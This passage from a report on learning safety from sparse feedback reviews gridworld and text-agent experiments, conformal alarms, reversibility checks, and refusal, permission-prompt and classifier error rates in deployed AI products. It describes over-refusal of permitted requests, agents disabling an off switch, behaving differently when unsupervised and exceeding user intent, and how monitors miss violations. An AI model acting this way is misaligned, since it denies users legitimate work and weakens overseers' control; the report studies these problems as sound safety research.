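| Side Effects: pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 43 (35–43); 0 (0–3) | 43 (43–43); 0 (0–0) | 35 / 35 |
| Off Switch: disabling an interruption mechanism | 42 | 42 (42–42); 0 (0–0) | 14 (0–42); 0 (0–0) | 38 / 14 |
| Absent Supervisor: crossing a punishment tile | 41 | 25 (17–41); 0 (0–1) | 41 (41–41); 0 (0–0) | 17 / 41 |
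| Boat Race: going the wrong way round | 20 | 20 (20–20); 0 (0–0) | 20 (2.7–20); 0 (0–26) | −10 / 12 |
| Whisky and Gold: taking an item that randomizes later actions | 44 | 44 (44–44); 0 (0–0) | 44 (44–44); 0 (0–0) | 44 / 44 |

The median number of warnings is zero in all ten combinations of model and gridworld, but in three of them at least one seed still triggered warnings in the final round. The benefit of the danger bit also varies. In Whisky and Gold, reward alone led to the safe policy. In Boat Race, both models already behaved safely with a fixed prompt, and the reward-only version made Claude worse. Gemini's low score in Off Switch is weak evidence about its rules, because its baselines scored about the same.

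Claude's result in Absent Supervisor shows that a count of warnings can miss violations. Crossing the forbidden tile always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The oracle warns when the hidden score falls below the visible reward, so it does not warn about supervised crossings. An agent that crossed the tile in two supervised episodes and avoided it in the third would average 25 points with no warnings, which matches the medians in the table. Gallego's text reports 41 points for Claude here, but that is the best of the three seeds.

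In the text scenarios, the learned rules led to zero warnings in the final round for both models and all three seeds. The baselines measure how often the models broke the hidden rule without the learned rules.

| Text scenario and violation | Score with learned rules, Claude / Gemini | Warnings in five episodes with a fixed prompt, each model | Reward-only warnings, Claude / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
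| Database migration: overwriting the schema | 46 / 46 | 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Deployment: bypassing a safety review | 47 / 45 | 5 | 0 / 5 |
| Compliance review: skimming documents | 39 / 39 | 15 | 0 / 0 |
| Support tickets: closing without resolving | 10 / 10 | 50 | 16 / 50 |
| Coding: using a plugin that corrupts later actions | 43 / 43 | 5 | 0 / 0 |

Gallego reports scores but doesn't count the safe actions that the learned rules forbid, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Some rules were precise. In Side Effects, Claude wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. Others were broad, such as a rule in Whisky and Gold to widen the avoided zone after any warning. That rule does little harm on a small grid with one hazard, but in a larger world it could forbid too many safe actions.

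The agent learns by triggering violations. In the one seed that Gallego reports round by round, Claude triggered 11 warnings across the five gridworlds in the first round and none afterwards. Such violations are acceptable in a simulation, but outside one, even the first overwritten database would be a real loss. Coarser feedback can add violations. When Gallego gave only one bit of feedback per episode in Boat Race, the agent went the wrong way for a whole round and triggered 45 warnings before it recovered.

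### False warnings and missing ones

Gallego also added spurious warnings to safe steps in the gridworlds, using only Claude. When half of the safe steps carried a false warning, the average score fell by 15%. Scores did not fall in Off Switch or in Whisky and Gold, but they fell by 19% in Side Effects and by 59% in Absent Supervisor.

More noise didn't always lower scores further. In Boat Race, a false-warning rate of 5% reduced the score from 20 to −10, while higher rates caused no lasting loss. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings mislead the model, whereas many alert it to the noise. If the other four environments kept their full scores at the 5% rate, as his description implies, the average loss across all five at that rate was 30%, twice the loss at 50%. With three seeds, chance could also explain part of these results. The 59% loss in Absent Supervisor is a fall from 41 to 17,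 and Claude's score there ranged from 17 to 41 even with a perfect oracle.

Gallego did not test missing warnings, which amount to wrong "safe" answers and are the more dangerous error for a one-sided learner. He expects them to do more harm than spurious warnings because they leave blind spots. His agent's defence against noise could add to that harm. Under one learned rule, an action counted as dangerous only if it had drawn a warning in at least two episodes, so the agent would ignore a real danger that the oracle flagged in only one.

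### An alarm with a chosen miss rate

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot alarm that lets the user choose how many missed violations to accept, rather than aiming for none. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranking of past cases to bound how unusual the next one will be. The method assumes only that old and new cases are interchangeable, as independent draws from the same source are.

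1. A person watches simulated runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The final states of the N stopped runs are the *error states*.
2. For each error state, the program measures the distance to the nearest other error state.
3. It sorts these N distances from smallest to largest and takes the k-th as the alarm radius, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
4. In use, the alarm goes off whenever the robot comes within that radius of any error state.

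A new error state is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls within the radius with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. The miss rate (the share of unsafe runs that trigger no alarm) is therefore at most ε on average over possible training sets, though it may be higher for a particular set.

The method can't guarantee zero misses because a future failure may be unlike any earlier one. The miss rate it guarantees, ε, must be at least 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of error states. With 25 error states, the lowest possible guarantee is about 3.8%, and a 1% guarantee requires 99 error states. The alarm treats every state far from known failures as safe, which is the opposite of the conservative rule's default.

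Suppose a person has flagged nine states whose nearest neighbours are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5 metres away. For a miss rate of at most 20%, k is 8 and the radius is 0.5 metres. For 10%, k is 9 and the radius is 1.5 metres. In three dimensions, the larger radius gives each alarm zone 27 times the volume, so more safe runs will probably pass through one. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also using the distance to the nearest safe state, and the bound on misses still holds.

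*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it added conformal prediction to SafeOpt, an algorithm that grows a certified set from a safe starting point. The method fell back on standard care less often and found better settings when its tolerance for violations was higher, but with a very low tolerance it may fall back on standard care and find nothing better.

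### How the alarm performed

In the main simulation, Feldman and colleagues flew a quadcopter whose controller didn't know where the obstacles were, and 52% of its demonstration flights crashed. They fitted the alarm to 25 crashes with ε = 20%, then ran 50 test flights that ended or changed course when the alarm sounded. None crashed, although the theorem's bound on crashes without warning was about 10% of flights (20% of 52%).

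They then repeated the fitting 20 times, each time with fresh data and 500 test flights. The average rate of crashes without warning stayed within the bound. On false alarms, the method did better than neural networks and support vector machines, and about as well as a random forest with balanced classes. They had to reserve 10 of the 25 crashes to calibrate the baselines' alarms, but could use all 25 to both fit and calibrate the nearest-neighbour method.

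The alarm also worked with camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Fitted to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, the alarm again had an average miss rate below ε, but each test set contained only 15 unsafe flights.

The bound weakens quickly if the failures change. For 25 error states and ε = 5%, a total variation distance of 0.1 between old and new failures raises the guaranteed limit on the miss rate to about 23%. When the researchers collected crashes on only one side of the room, the alarm missed many more crashes as flights on the other side became common. Including some crashes from both sides kept the miss rate near 5%, even when the proportion from each side changed.

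Using the alarm to change the robot's behaviour can itself cause such a shift. When Feldman and colleagues made the controller avoid the alarm zones, 32% of 50 flights still crashed, because the new paths led to new crashes near the obstacles' corners. Crashes fell from 52% to 14% when they instead left the controller unchanged until its plan entered an alarm zone, and then steered it towards a recorded safe flight.

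### A simulator in place of the oracle

Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, aim to detect every violation without using safety labels. They assume that a robot that enters an unsafe state can never return to a safe one. So if a robot takes an action from a safe state and can still get back to that state, the action can't have led to an unsafe state.

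The program simulates a proposed action and searches for a sequence of further actions that leads back. If it finds one, it permits the action. Otherwise it has the robot's controller propose another, and it ends the run after a fixed number of failed attempts. The search samples action sequences at random and has limited time, so it may miss an existing return path and cause a false alarm. A safe action that can't be undone also causes a false alarm.

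Exact returns are hard to find, so the program accepts any path that ends within a distance δ of the starting state. This leaves a gap in the argument that no violations are missed, because a point close to a safe state may be unsafe. The argument also depends on the simulator matching the real robot.

Pflueger and Everett compared the program with a perfect oracle to measure both false alarms and missed violations. They simulated 300,000 runs of ten steps each, in which a robot moved at random among 15 obstacles. With a tolerance of δ = 0.075, the program and the oracle disagreed 264,064 times, at an average distance of 0.302 from the nearest constraint. With δ = 0.15, they disagreed 27,974 times, at an average distance of 0.081. The disagreements were all false alarms, and made up about 8.8% and 0.9% of the checks if every run lasted ten steps. The looser tolerance removed about nine tenths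 of the false alarms in this test, but Pflueger and Everett acknowledge that it makes missed violations more likely.

The experiments also used the program to protect agents during training on two tasks, with ten random seeds for each. In cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns more reward by letting the pole lean. In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a sinkhole. The table gives the average final reward and the share of training episodes with a violation.

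| Method | Cartpole reward | Cartpole violations | Navigation reward | Navigation violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 542 | 77.3% | 959 | 4.6% |
| Learned estimate of reversibility | 539 | 35.1% | 968 | 4.0% |
| Learned policy for returning to the start | 120 | 58.5% | 376 | 6.1% |
| Perfect safety oracle | 538 | 0% | 782 | 0% |
| Search for a return path | 534 | 0% | 843 | 0% |

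Compared with no safety check, the search reduced the reward by less than 2% in cartpole and about 12% in navigation. Its apparent advantage over the perfect oracle in navigation may be chance, since rewards varied by about 100 points between seeds. Both tasks suit the method because the environments end an episode at the first violation, so the agent can never return from an unsafe state. With a speed limit, a car can break the limit and slow down again, so the method would wrongly classify speeding as safe because a return path exists.

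### Tests on hardware

Robots and motors have noise, wear and faults that a simulator may leave out. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, used a variant of SafeOpt to tune six numbers that determine how strongly an electric motor's three controllers react to errors in speed and current. The oracle was the motor itself, which they ran with each proposed setting to measure performance and safety.

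Wang and colleagues distinguish hard limits, such as a maximum current, from soft ones, such as a minimum standard of performance. They report that no trial on the motor broke the hard safety limit, that the method met its high-probability safety criterion, and that it found good settings in fewer trials than other safe methods. They couldn't measure coverage because nobody knows the motor's true safe set.

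Such methods guarantee safety only if their confidence intervals are valid. Wang and colleagues note that in practice this depends on well-chosen model settings. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which badly chosen settings led to safety violations.

Researchers also tend to use narrower safety margins than the theorems require. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* reports tuning a real quadrotor without failures, using a margin of two standard deviations. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) describes this value as widely used. With this margin, a setting at the edge of the certified set has a 2.3% chance of being forbidden, even if the model is exactly right. Twenty independent trials at the edge would have a 37% chance of including at least one violation.

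Hardware also limits the number of tests. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* ran 60 rounds in simulation but fewer on real quadcopters because the batteries ran down. Feldman and colleagues made 30 real flights, five for each of six routes, after one of them watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 as unsafe. They set ε at 9.6%, aiming for unsafe behaviour in at most 5% of flights. The quadcopter kept away from the alarm zones, with occasional exceptions. Even 30 independent flights without a violation would rule out only violation rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence.

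More complex machines would need more trials. According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), such methods may struggle to expand the safe region at all when they tune more than ten parameters.

### What the clean records support

The same calculation applies to the simulated results without violations. The upper limit depends on what counts as an independent test.

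| Experiment | Unit without a violation | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego, one text scenario and model | Final-round episode | 15 | 18% |
| Gallego, one text scenario and model | Separately learned set of rules | 3 | 63% |
| Pflueger and Everett, cartpole | Training run | 10 | 26% |
| Feldman and colleagues, alarm with unknown obstacles | Test flight | 50 | 5.8% |
| Pflueger and Everett, random movement among obstacles | Simulated run | 300,000 | 0.001% |

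Gallego's 15 episodes show how well three particular sets of rules worked. They provide much less evidence about how often the method would produce a bad set, because each seed produced only one set of rules. Feldman and colleagues' 50 flights likewise tested a single fitted alarm.

The 300,000 runs support a far stronger claim, but only for a robot that moves at random in a simple simulated room. An agent that benefits from violations, like the one in Road Runner, could fail far more often.

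## Observations of over-restriction in deployed AI systems

Deployed language models and agents show how false alarms interfere with people's work when developers lean towards caution. These systems are not strictly one-sided learners, because their developers accept some missed violations and no theorem limits how many.

### How developers measure refusals

A refusal test gives a model harmful requests that it should refuse and harmless requests that resemble them. The share of harmful requests that the model helps with is its rate of missed violations, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses is its false-alarm rate. Researchers need both rates because a model that refuses everything would have no missed violations.

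The practice of testing models on safe requests that look like unsafe ones goes back to *XSTest* (2023), which found that several leading models refused such requests. It traced the problem to oversensitivity to certain words. One of its safe prompts asks for Harry Potter's criminal history. *OR-Bench* (2024) added a way to generate such prompts automatically in large numbers. It also cites a borderline case from OpenAI, in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

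*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, tested for over-refusal with 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A second language model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal counted as false alarms.

Current models do well on older tests of over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found the classic over-refusal suites "close to saturated". Researchers can no longer learn much from those suites about which model is more cautious.

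### Both errors in the same model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both errors for several of the company's models. The general tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them once through its API with no added instructions, and once with the Claude.ai app's standing instructions. A separate test covers cybersecurity requests to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful requests the model helped with, and the second is the share of permitted requests it failed to help with.

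| Model | API, no added instructions | Claude.ai | Claude Code, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33%; 0% | 0.47%; 0.34% | 9.7%; 1.6% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66%; 0.09% | 1.46%; 0.47% | 16.4%; 0.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33%; 0.59% | 0.80%; 1.54% | 9.3%; 3.1% |

Within a single model, more caution brings more false alarms. The app's instructions cut Fable 5.1's missed violations by a factor of eleven but raised its false alarms from zero to about one in 300. This tradeoff varies between models. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 made fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 5, and in Claude Code it missed about as many violations with half the false alarms. By contrast, in an earlier comparison, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

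Small differences in the last column mean little because the Claude Code test has only 61 permitted prompts, each run ten times. A rate of 1.6% could come from one prompt that the model refused every time. The figures for harmful requests are probably too high, because Anthropic's graders counted some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

These tests also leave out the separate classifiers that screen requests in Anthropic's products, because Anthropic switched them off. Even if a model refuses 0% of the harmless prompts here, users may still have some of those prompts blocked.

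*RefusalBench* (2026), an independent test of five models on prompts about biological research, gave very different results. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the whole set, including prompts outside the harmless tier. Those three had almost no false alarms because they refused almost nothing. The published rates imply that both Claude models refused all 120 prompts outside the harmless tier, so Opus 4.7 refused more harmless prompts than Sonnet 4.6 without refusing any more of the others.

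RefusalBench has only 12 harmless prompts, with five trials each, so its percentages could change considerably with different prompts. Framing also matters, since one alternative framing raised Nova Pro's refusal rate on the whole set from 0.6% to 86.7%. Still, 91.7% is so far from the rates in Anthropic's table that the subject of the prompts must matter a great deal, even allowing for the different models. An average refusal rate over 16 policy areas can therefore be low even if the model is nearly useless for one profession.

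### Approving without looking

Coding agents ask an overseer for decisions many times an hour. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits. That comparison is suggestive, but people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

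An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. That would affect the overall refusal rate more than its decline over a session. Anthropic ran the study in support of a product that replaces these prompts, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it.

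Users also avoid permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automatic approval because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

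### A worn-down overseer is a worse oracle

The theorems on deferring account for the number of questions but assume that every answer is equally reliable. If false alarms tire the overseer, extra questions make later answers less reliable, and the errors are dangerous because a tired overseer tends to call forbidden cases safe.

Suppose a session contains four dangerous commands. One agent rarely asks for approval and misses one of the four, but shows the user the other three among its first few prompts. Another asks about every command and shows the user all four, but only after 50 harmless prompts. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the user would stop an average of 0.51 dangerous commands with the first agent (3 × 17%) and 0.20 with the second (4 × 5%), so more dangerous commands would run with the second agent even though it flagged all four.

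The overseer's approval also comes to carry almost no information. If a user approves every safe command and 95% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the user caught 99% of dangerous commands, an approval would multiply those odds by 100. A learner that trusted the less careful user's approvals could certify forbidden cases. Asking three times wouldn't help much, since it would triple the number of prompts and the same tired person would answer all three.

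Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This fits the idea that manual approval offers weak protection. However, a language model graded the harm, and users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

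### Error rates of automatic approval

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, are allowed without any check. The classifier is a language model that judges the rest in two stages. The first stage quickly allows or blocks the action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully and may overrule the first.

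Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions taken by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The developers chose to let through more than twice as many dangerous actions to cut false alarms to about a twentieth. The choice makes sense for long tasks. If blocks are independent, a task with 100 harmless actions has a 67% chance of finishing without a false alarm when both stages are used, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance with the first stage alone.

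The same trade-off affects human reviewers of blocked actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would block about 93 dangerous ones and 8,500 harmless ones, so a reviewer would see about 91 false alarms for every dangerous action. With both stages, the reviewer would see about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones, roughly five false alarms for every dangerous action.

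Most blocks never reach a person. The classifier's decision goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional article, claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

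The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned permission checks off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Those commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, whereas judging the 52 real cases often depended on what the user had meant to allow.

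Claude Code's auto mode did much worse in a harder test, which besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich varied how specific and how risky the instructions were in four routine maintenance tasks. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%). This account is second-hand and the scenarios aren't a sample of ordinary work, but the results suggest that a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on one company's traffic may not hold for tasks where the user's instructions are vague.

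### Safeguards that blocked too much

Anthropic chose to over-restrict Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, and later relaxed some of the restrictions. Classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and about copying the model's abilities into another model. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told the user. At launch, Anthropic called these safeguards "stricter than would be ideal".

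Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that the company expected the model's safeguards, which could switch flagged requests to a weaker model, to activate in less than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, saw the switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. API customers got no answer to a flagged request unless they had enabled the switch.

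Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger than for any earlier model. Like the conservative rule, the margin is meant to admit only requests that look very clearly safe, but it comes with no proof that every admitted request is safe. An updated classifier at the end of June flagged still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

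A separate post by Anthropic lists what fell inside the margin. The company was willing to allow most "low-risk dual use" work, such as listing publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols, but still blocked a large fraction of it. It also blocked some purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, described the harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that these changes had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, and that people could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and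 molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A false alarm does less harm when the request is sent to a weaker model, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. For some work, though, that difference is the only reason to use the stronger model. The classifiers for Fable 5.1, released in September, fired so consistently on Anthropic's tests of cyber capability that the company rates the model's performance in that area at nearly the level of Opus 4.8. On ordinary defensive coding, they blocked significantly less than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but still more than Opus 5's.

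Users can judge over-restriction only if they know it is happening. The programmer Simon Willison records that Anthropic at first hid its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. The company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It then called hiding them the wrong trade-off and began to show users when a request had gone to a weaker model.

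### Who decides what counts as a false alarm

The reported 85% fall in biology is in switches between models, not false alarms, so it can't be used to work out how many of the remaining blocks were mistakes. Counting mistakes requires knowing the true safe set, which nobody does. Anthropic selects the prompts for its refusal tests and labels them by its own usage policy. For defensive coding it sampled real traffic instead, which is closer to actual use, but a language model decided which sessions were purely defensive. Real traffic may also understate the harm blocks do, because people who expect a refusal may stop asking.

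The correct label for a request can change over time. In June, Anthropic intended Fable 5 to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. In September, it decided that Fable 5.1 should allow searches for flaws in source code but still block them in compiled programs. Refusing to look for a subtle flaw in a customer's source code, which had been correct under the earlier policy, therefore became a false alarm.
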